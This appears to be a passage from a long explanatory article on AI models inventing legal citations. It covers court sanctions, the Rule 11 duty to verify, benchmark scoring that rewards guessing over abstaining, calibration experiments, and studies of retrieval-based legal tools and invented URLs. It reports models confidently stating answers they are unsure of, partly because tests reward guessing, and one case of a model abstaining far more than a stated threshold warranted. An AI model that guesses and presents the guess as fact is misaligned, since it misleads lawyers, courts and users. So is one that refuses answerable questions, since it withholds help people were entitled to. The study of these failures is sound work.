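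The lawyer had 40 years of experience and no disciplinary record, and he had spent six hours revising the AI draft. He admitted the errors promptly. The court still removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, both sides submitted invented cases. FindLaw reports that the cases appeared in three documents and that all four lawyers had signed filings. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi raised the matter on its own initiative in a 2025 order.

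The two out-of-state lawyers had used AI without verifying the output. Their local colleagues had signed the briefs without reviewing them and did not know about the AI. In June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four from the case and barred the out-of-state lawyers from the district for two years. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and the other two $2,500 and $3,500, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*.

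Only *Withers* is mainly about cases that don't exist. Elrod wrote that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognize. The bounds for arbitrary facts don't explain such errors well.

Penalties can be much higher. The largest that Vaquill reports for an American lawyer is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court found that the lawyer had deleted the invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they supposedly supported.

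### The duty to check

In federal trial courts, the duty comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer or self-represented party who presents a paper to the court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a reasonable argument for changing it. They must believe this after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Castel reasoned that an invented opinion is not existing law, so citing one cannot meet the standard.

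The certification also covers later conduct. A lawyer who keeps relying on a brief after learning that its cases don't exist breaks the rule again, even if the original mistake was innocent.

The standard for sanctions depends on who raises the problem. Under the precedents Castel applied, a court that acts on its own must find bad faith. If the opposing party asks for sanctions, unreasonable conduct is enough, but the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would only have been unreasonable, but that Schwartz acted in bad faith because he had failed to find *Varghese*, had good reason to think it didn't exist, and avoided confirming this.

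Some courts have considered rules specifically about AI. The Fifth Circuit proposed that filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the proposal after many commenters said that existing rules already required accuracy.

In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules (No. SC2026-0673) to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). The requirement clearly covers fabricated cases and wrong page numbers. It is less clear whether it covers a real, correctly cited case whose holding the filer misdescribes. Rule 11 can cover that fault, since a misdescribed case may leave an argument with no basis in existing law.

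### Is inevitability an excuse?

A filer might argue that nobody should be punished for hallucinations if they are inevitable. The Fifth Circuit came close to accepting that they are. Judge Elrod wrote that the problem "has no end in sight" because it arises from how developers train and structure AI programs, and cited OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. OpenAI's conclusion is more optimistic because a model can abstain from answering.

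But the court drew the opposite conclusion from the filer's. Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risk was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". This is the better argument, because the duty applies to what a person files, and a lawyer can look up a case whatever the lower bound on a model's errors. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision.

A known error rate also makes checking more important. In Naser's audit, models invented about 16% of academic references. If they invented legal citations at the same rate, and the errors were independent, a brief with ten unchecked citations would have a more than 80% chance of containing at least one invented case. Even at a 1% rate, about one such brief in ten would contain one.

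The excuse that hallucination is inevitable also conflicts with the one lawyers have usually given, that they had no reason to expect it. Schwartz, for example, testified that he thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own".

The case for leniency is stronger for people without lawyers. Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, and a person with no legal training may be able to find a case but not to tell whether it supports an argument. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may also have no better source of help than a chatbot. These reasons justify more leniency for misdescribed cases than for fabricated ones, because searching for a citation takes little legal knowledge. Courts sometimes penalize unrepresented people, and Elrod cites one whom a court ordered to pay the costs of responding to fabricated citations.

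The companies that sell these tools can also bear responsibility. Pfefferkorn argues that they should not oversell their products or hide the products' shortcomings, since many lawyers in the study had not understood that the tools make errors. Better warnings would help, but the Sixth Circuit held in *Farris* that the duty to verify applies whatever tool a lawyer uses.

A related dispute is whether AI errors deserve different treatment from human ones. Sobel, Liu and Park argue that they do not, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, because the form of a defective citation doesn't show whether a person or an AI made the error. Rule 11 already allows courts to treat both the same way. A reasonable check can miss a transposed page number, but anyone who tries to read a nonexistent case should discover that it doesn't exist, whoever or whatever made it up.

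No one knows whether sanctions make lawyers more careful. Garner points out that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check citations, and that firms have little reason to publicize a change in their habits.

### Invented cases in legal databases

Courts that punish invented citations usually have to name them in published opinions. Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his order, with a watermark warning people not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis copied the text into their databases and added links to the cases it cited. Within a few days they replaced the text with an image of the pages and added disclaimers, according to UNC Law Library.

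Lexis and Westlaw now put a notice at the top of decisions that discuss suspected hallucinations, and they try not to link the invented citations. They have sometimes failed and linked an invented citation to the real case at the same volume and page. In early June 2026, Lexis had notices on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

The precautions seem to have worked for *Varghese*. Other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times by then, but only one, the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher*, had cited *Varghese* by name, as an example of an invented case.

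Text from court records could also end up in the training data of later models. An opinion that names an invented case normally explains that the case doesn't exist, and a model can learn this from the same passage. But the explanation may be separated from the citation if a developer's software splits the opinion into pieces. Westlaw and Lexis add their notices afterwards, so a developer who used the courts' own copies would not have them.

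Briefs that nobody challenged are more worrying, because nothing in them warns the reader that a case is invented. Another lawyer may copy the citation into a new brief, and the second citation makes the case look more credible. Zhao and colleagues raise a similar concern about science, where both people and AI systems draw on papers that contain invented references.

The effect on models is probably small so far. The 889 decisions on Lexis are about 0.02% of the more than 4 million American cases. Models seem to need many exposures to memorize a fact, so they are unlikely to learn an invented case that appears in one brief. *Varghese* appears in far more texts, but most of them describe it as fake.

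If invented cases became common in legal texts, models could repeat them like any other widespread error in the training data. Kalai and Vempala's bound does not cover such repeated errors.

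## Abstention, and the scoring that discourages it

When Schwartz asked ChatGPT for more cases, it could have replied that it knew of none. The bounds don't rule out that reply. Post-training could teach models to reply this way, and to some extent it has. Kalai and colleagues argue in their *Nature* paper that models still guess largely because developers judge them by tests on which guessing scores better than abstaining.

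### Why guessing wins

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Guessing is therefore the better choice however small *p* is. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about three right and 997 wrong, but it will outscore a model that declines all 1,000 questions because wrong answers lose no points.

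The OpenAI preprint proves that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. If two models have the same information, and one abstains when uncertain while the other guesses, the guesser gets the higher score, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring version will pick it. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect more directly if it rewards only right answers and treats an abstention like an error. OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't themselves cause hallucinations, but says that accuracy-only leaderboards motivate developers to build models that guess.

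The preprint reviews ten influential benchmarks. Nine of them mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know":

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR and Humanity's Last Exam, which ask questions with set answers
- Omni-MATH and MATH, which consist of mathematics problems
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions
- SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software

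The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates each response from 1 to 10. Its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Language models also grade responses in three of the other nine benchmarks, so a convincing wrong answer sometimes earns the point.

The review establishes how these tests are scored, but few of them ask about arbitrary facts such as case citations. This scoring could explain invented citations only if a habit of guessing at mathematics or multiple-choice questions carries over to references. That carryover is plausible, but a review of scoring rules can't show that it happens.

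### Penalties for wrong answers

Some human exams discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. India's engineering entrance exam does this, and the American SAT used to. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty for an error | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
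|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

(The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

An invented case in a court filing can hurt a lawyer far more than a correct citation helps. If a correct citation earns 1 point, an invented one loses 99, and abstaining scores 0, a model should give a citation only when it is more than 99% likely to be real. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 99, or −9. Even the references that models repeated in Naser's audit, 89% of which were real, would lose about 10 points each on average.

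The right threshold depends on what the user will do with the answer. A lawyer who looks up every case before relying on it loses only a few minutes to an invented one, and might prefer to see any case with at least an even chance of being real.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the threshold in the question itself. Without a stated threshold, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and a model that suits one threshold will do badly at another. A single model can be the best at every stated threshold by answering when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise, which the preprint calls behavioral calibration. An auditor can test for this by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence percentage.

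They also want these rules in the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench. They think another specialized hallucination test would do little while hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

### The SimpleQA experiment

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced it, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Kalai and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models of 2025, and the last three rows below apply different penalties to their results:

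| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Unanswered | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but the other model scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about a twelfth of a point. With a penalty of one point, both models would have scored higher by declining every question, because most of their answers were wrong.

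In the main experiment, Kalai and colleagues put the questions to four frontier models with different instructions about abstaining, and only some prompts stated the scoring. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the stated rule, under which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention the threshold *t*. (Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns this into the penalty rule above.) The models abstained more as *t* rose, so they did respond to the stated scoring. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, they all scored below a model that always abstains, which means that fewer than 75% and 90%, respectively, of the answers they gave were right.

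Kalai and colleagues also checked whether two answers from the same model agreed, since a model that gives different answers to the same question is probably guessing. Accuracy scoring can't reward withholding an answer when the two disagree, because doing so never adds a right answer and sometimes removes one.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A model may abstain more because of how a prompt is worded, without weighing the penalty. Moon tested this on four small open models, each at three stages of post-training, using 500 factual questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention.

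Abstention was already over 90%, so it could not rise much. But without the extra line, it fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose, which a ceiling alone can't explain.

Moon then showed each model its own answer, along with the probability that it was correct, so that the model didn't have to judge its own confidence, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment did better, so the result may have little bearing on today's leading chatbots.

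Larger models also depart from stated thresholds. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B's confidence predicted its errors very well, but the model gave that confidence too little weight when deciding whether to answer. An extra percentage point of confidence affected the decision only about as much as lowering the threshold by 0.66 points. Moon cites an example of excessive caution in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

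A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. In Moon's version, the model first answers and then judges whether its answer is correct. A program converts this judgment into a probability, using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the probability is too low. The results for the small models were:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
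| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

This worked fairly well when the known answers came from the same set of questions. But when Moon set the conversion using one trivia collection and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, the program did worse at 0.75 than it would have by abstaining on every question. A threshold tuned on general knowledge may therefore fail on case law.

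The 99% threshold for citations is especially hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a model's citations are at least 99% reliable, a developer would have to check about 300 in a row and find no errors. The developer would then have to repeat the test for other types of request.

### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

Some prominent tests now penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of difficult factual questions whose main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives zero for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, the testing company that runs it, reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025.

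The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and declined questions. A model that gets 70% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4% is wrong on 1.2% of all questions and declines nearly 29%.

On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%, followed by the much smaller LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. A model can achieve a low rate without knowing much, provided it declines to answer when it doesn't know. On an earlier version, Artificial Analysis reported a best accuracy of 57%, for GPT-5.5, and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%, for Grok 4.20. Because the test has changed, the difference isn't a clean measure of progress.

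Anthropic scores factual questions in a similar way. Without web search, the earlier Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% of Anthropic's internal set of hard questions right and was unsure on 12.9%, according to hugobowne's summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*. It got the remaining 27% wrong, or about two errors for every abstention.

Later system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe uneven progress. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. In July, its system card for Claude Opus 5 described "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Better knowledge of the subject would not necessarily fix this failure to report uncertainty.

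The penalties in these tests are also mild compared with the harm an invented case causes. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives each wrong answer a penalty of 1, so answering improves the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%. A model tuned perfectly to this score would cite a case that was only slightly more likely than not to exist.

At least one general leaderboard now penalizes wrong answers. According to Raschka's *aa intelligence index*, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's main index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination on it. The other 85% comes from different evaluations. Suppose a model answers half the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, answers a fifth of the rest wrongly, and abstains on the remainder. If the index simply adds the weighted percentages, one more guess raises this model's total only if the guess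 has a better than 56% chance of being right.

Other testers deliberately encourage guessing. When Epoch AI runs *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, it tells models that the task is "a guessing game, not a test" and that errors carry no penalty. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a model can recall, and Epoch AI at least states the rule. But it can't show whether a model would admit ignorance when a user needed it to.

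### What users lose when a model abstains

People use chatbots to get answers, and few would keep using one that declined 63% of their questions. SimpleQA exaggerates the problem, because its questions were chosen to be hard for the models of the time. Compared with o4-mini, GPT-5-mini gave 4.6 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 56 fewer wrong ones, or about 12 fewer errors for each right answer lost. That looks like a good trade for most purposes, although the two models differ in more than how often they abstain.

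Avoiding errors by abstaining means withholding more correct answers when a model can't tell which of its answers are wrong. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, the model had to withhold about half of its correct answers to avoid most of its errors. A developer might reasonably decide that users asking for film recommendations would not accept this.

A model can also give part of an answer. The OpenAI preprint mentions hedging, leaving out details and asking questions, and gives "Sometime in autumn" as an alternative to inventing an exact birthday. A model asked for a precedent could explain the legal rule and say that it can't name a case with confidence. A test that accepts only a full citation would give this response no credit, though it would help a lawyer more than a fabricated case like *Varghese*.

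### Would new scoring change training?

Kalai and colleagues put questions to models that were already trained, so their experiment doesn't test whether new benchmarks would lead developers to train models differently. Even a developer who wanted to teach a model to abstain might find it difficult.

Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold not used in training, although it should have answered more often at the lower threshold. At 0.75 it answered only 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. Training on four thresholds produced more sensible behavior, though the added line still made the model guess again. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored better than always abstaining at a threshold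 not used in its training.

Training a model for a fixed penalty seems easier than teaching it to follow any penalty a user might state. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models by telling them the penalty for a wrong answer, up to 100 points, and asking them to maximize their expected score. By Moon's account, stating the penalty only partly changed abstention, but models trained separately for each penalty did better at high penalties than a threshold applied from outside the model. A company that sells legal research tools could therefore train a cautious model for them, even if a general chatbot has to serve people who want guesses.

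Developers may also accept more errors to get more right answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error, though a test of accuracy alone would have shown an improvement.

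## What retrieval changes

A chatbot that can look up a case doesn't have to choose between guessing and abstaining. Retrieval weakens the main bounds on hallucination but leaves some sources of error unaffected. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sell AI tools that search a legal database before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) quotes LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations and a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero".

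### How a retrieval system answers a question

Suppose a lawyer asks whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing it, which is the point Schwartz needed to support. A typical system works as follows:

1. A program turns the question into a search query.
2. It compares the query with an index, which is a searchable copy of a collection such as published court opinions. A simple system looks for matching words. Others use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and look for passages whose numbers are close to the query's.
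3. The program adds the best-matching passages to the model's prompt, along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer with citations to the passages.

The model still writes one word at a time and can still draw on what it learned in training. But if a retrieved passage contains the right volume and page number, the model only has to copy them.

### Facts in the index are no longer missing

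In Kalai and Vempala's theorem, an algorithm can learn about true statements only from the training documents. An index is a second source, so the relevant missing mass is now the probability that a question concerns a fact in neither the training data nor the index. Suppose 20% of users' questions concern facts missing from the training data, and the index covers 95% of those. Even if the search always works, the system lacks the answer to 1% of questions, and the argument for the bound still applies to them. A calibrated system would get about 1% of questions wrong instead of about 20%.

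The monofact rate can't estimate this smaller missing mass, because an index isn't a random sample of what people write, so a developer has to measure the index's coverage directly. Coverage should be high for published court opinions and lower when a tool searches a narrower collection.

### Looking a fact up takes almost no memory

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compare storing facts in a model's parameters with looking them up. Suppose a model must be able to store any set of facts about *N* people, and attribute *a* (such as birthplace) has $V_a$ possible values. If each parameter holds *b* bits, the number of parameters *P* must satisfy

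$$P \ge \frac{N}{b}\sum_a \log_2 V_a$$

The proof counts possibilities, as Guo and Li's does. The parameters have at most $2^{bP}$ settings, and every possible set of facts needs its own setting.

In Houliston and colleagues' experiments, each person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, or about 31 bits of information per person. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model would need about 156 million parameters to store these facts for ten million people.

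A model that can query a database needs far fewer parameters than one that must memorize the facts. Houliston and colleagues describe a transformer with at most eight layers that can answer every question about a person's attributes by querying a database. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people or values. It identifies the attribute the user wants, writes the matching database command, copies the person's name into it, and copies the returned value into the answer.

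They then trained small models both ways. The models that memorized needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact. The models with a database also needed more parameters at first, because they memorized the facts instead of learning to use the database. Beyond about 1,000 facts, they learned to use it, the number of parameters they needed stopped growing, and they could answer questions about databases they had never seen.

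The researchers also fine-tuned existing models with up to 8 billion parameters. Memorizing thousands of new facts made the models, especially the smaller ones, worse at an unrelated test of choosing sensible sentence endings. Learning to use the database had almost no such effect, and it took fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough examples.

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that the chance of a model without tools guessing an unpredictable value falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to specify it, while a model with the right tool gets the value in one call. The first page of a 2008 opinion in the *Federal Reporter*, for example, takes about 15.6 bits to specify, so a random guess is right about once in 48,000 tries. *T1* (2025) gives an arithmetic example in which a model has to memorize a large table to judge whether sums are correct, but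 needs to memorize none of it if it has a calculator. Similarly, a case database can let a model check whether a citation exists without having memorized it.

These proofs assume that the tool returns the right value. That is realistic when a lawyer knows a case's name and wants its page number, but less realistic when the lawyer wants a case that supports an argument, because no single database field holds the answer.

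### A question with no true answer stays unanswerable

If no case supports an argument, a larger index won't contain one. An empty search result could indicate this to the model, but similarity search returns the closest passages even when none is relevant.

Magesh and colleagues saw this when they asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The answer named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided. The search had probably matched the judge's first name with the plaintiff's surname.

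Retrieval can still help with some false premises. The researchers' main test included 22 questions that misstated the law, and the tools were more accurate on these than on any other type. When one question assumed that government negligence could violate due process, Lexis+ AI corrected it and cited cases that held otherwise. Correcting a user is harder when no court has addressed the point, because there is no ruling to retrieve.

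### Where the remaining errors come from

A system can fail because the index lacks the answer, because the search misses it, or because the model misdescribes what the search found. Let *c* be the share of questions the index covers, *s* the share of those for which the search finds the right source, *a* the share of misses that the model answers anyway, and *m* the share of found sources that it misdescribes. If every answer without the right source is wrong, then

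$$\text{error rate} = (1 - cs)\,a + cs\,m$$

Suppose the index covers 95% of questions, the search succeeds on 90% of those, the model answers 40% of the misses, and it misdescribes 5% of what it finds. Out of 1,000 questions:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Source found and described correctly | 812 |
| Source found but misdescribed | 43 |
| Source not found, model answers anyway | 58 |
| Source not found, model abstains | 87 |

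The error rate is about 10%, and answers without a source account for about 6 of those percentage points. The next table shows what happens if a developer improves one part at a time.

| Change | Answers without a source | Misdescribed sources | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 4.3% | 10.1% |
| The index covers every question | 4.0% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| The search succeeds 99% of the time | 2.4% | 4.7% | 7.1% |
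| The model misdescribes only 1% of sources | 5.8% | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| The model always abstains after a miss | 0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

With these numbers, abstaining after a failed search helps most, so a model that has learned to guess will lose much of the benefit of retrieval. Perfect coverage and search would still leave a 5% error rate, all from misdescribed sources.

A model that lacks the right source won't necessarily cite an invented case. If the software allows citations only to retrieved passages, the model can cite a real but irrelevant case, but it can't make one up. If the model writes its citations freely, it can do either.

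### A test of the legal research tools of 2024

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched large collections of cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI searched only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4, which had no search.

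Eighty questions covered general legal research, 70 covered the law of a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and the other 22 had false premises. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick ones that the tools had already failed, and graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently checked 48 answers and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

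An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to respond, or if the answer was correct but its main claims had no citations.

| Tool (2024 version) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
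| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | just over 1 in 6 |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of them. But when the two Thomson Reuters tools gave answers, these were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's, so part of their advantage came from answering fewer questions.

An answer counts as hallucinated if even one statement in it is false, so longer answers are more likely to be counted. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words per answer with the same error rate per word, about 26% of its answers would have contained an error. Length may therefore explain about half the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

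The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could infer likely causes of the hallucinations. The figures below are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, and an answer can have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
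| The model reasoned badly about the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Searching the law is difficult because similar words can have unrelated meanings. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", a different concept. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence.

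Westlaw's search often found relevant documents, but its model then misread them. One answer gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. Another presented a defendant's policy, which the court was only describing, as the court's own. Together, the two tables imply that bad reasoning contributed to errors in about 20% of Westlaw's answers but only about 5% of Lexis's. Better search alone would have fixed only a minority of Westlaw's errors.

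### The companies' objections

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and critics reasonably objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not a fair match for Lexis+ AI. TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI* reproduces a news report that many saw the study as "comparing apples to oranges". Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times, but LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the company agreed to provide it shortly after the first results came out. In the updated study, the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

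The other dispute is over what counts as a hallucination. When LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in 2024, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection" and that the promise covered only linked citations. A link to a real case can satisfy that promise even if the case doesn't support the answer. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could also satisfy it by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question.

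A guarantee that every cited case exists would have prevented most of the trouble in *Mata*, and an error rate of 17% doesn't mean that 17% of citations were invented. But lawyers also need to know what a case decided, and a label such as "hallucination-free" suggests that they can rely on the tool for that too.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, and they write that their rates don't estimate how often the tools err in everyday use. They were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, and even much lower rates would have shown that it hadn't.

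### Newer legal tools

These results describe products that the companies have since replaced or updated. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and that Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August. The models behind such tools have also improved much since 2024, so the old error rates probably overstate how often today's products make errors.

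Outsiders have had trouble measuring the error rates of newer legal research tools. According to Vaquill, which sells a competing product, Westlaw declined to take part in a 2025 benchmark by the testing company Vals AI, and Lexis withdrew from it. The lawyer in *Farris* used CoCounsel, and the resulting false quotations show that the newer tools can still produce serious errors, but one brief isn't enough to estimate how often they do.

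### Invented web addresses

More recently, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by general chatbots with web search. They collected 23,269 addresses from ten systems' answers to the same 100 research questions. Most of the systems were from 2025, and two were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report.

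If an address didn't work, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted it as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

| System | Addresses that don't work | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
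| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The other five systems invented between 3.2% and 8.7% of their addresses. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but a real page that nobody archived also counts as invented, so the rates could be too high.

They conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of addresses than ordinary models with search, 10.7% compared with 4.8%. That difference comes entirely from Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight ordinary models did. An agent's design therefore seems to matter more than how many searches it does.

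A system that only copied addresses from its search results would cite some stale ones but shouldn't invent any. For four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, every address that failed appeared to be invented. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models wrote addresses without relying on the search results, although they couldn't see inside the systems to confirm it. If so, the models were still guessing despite having search. One remedy would be software that lets a model cite only pages it has opened.

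The researchers tested a different remedy, a small program called urlhealth that a model can use to check its own URLs and replace bad ones. On 435 questions, the share of URLs that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate, less favorable breakdown in the paper still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's URLs as probably invented. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of URLs, often because websites blocked it, but when the researchers opened a sample of these in a browser, most were real.

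The model also has to act on the result of the check. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano ran the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged, and 7.5% of its final addresses didn't work.

### From invented cases to misdescribed ones

As coverage and search improve, answers without a source become rarer and misdescribed sources make up more of the remaining errors. In the worked example, misdescribed sources rise from 42% of errors to 100% once coverage and search are perfect. This is mainly because the other errors disappear, as the rate of misdescribed sources rises only from 4.3% to 5%.

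The legal evidence fits this pattern. Magesh and colleagues give 20 examples of hallucinations from the three tools, and none is a wholly invented case. One is an invented paragraph in a real set of court rules, and most of the rest misstate real cases, statutes or articles. But the researchers chose the examples, so they may not be typical. The researchers also cite a report that Lexis+ AI referred in 2024 to cases supposedly decided in 2025, which suggests that its safeguards against invented cases sometimes failed.

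Dahl and colleagues found that models without search very often misdescribed cases when asked about their holdings. So the errors that courts now see more of, such as the false quotations in *Fletcher*, may be old ones that are more noticeable because invented cases have become rarer. Court decisions seldom name the tool used, so these errors may also come from tools without retrieval.

A direct test would be to give one model the same requests with and without search, and count invented and misdescribed cases separately. Court records could also help. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis plans to label suspected hallucinations in court decisions by type, separating fictional citations and case names from fictional quotations and holdings attributed to real cases. Researchers could use those labels to track how the mix in court filings changes from year to year.

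## Checking citations after they are written

Retrieval gives a model the right source before it writes, and software can check each citation afterwards. For a court case, the first check is to look up the volume and page and see whether the named case is there.

### Looking a case up instead of asking a model

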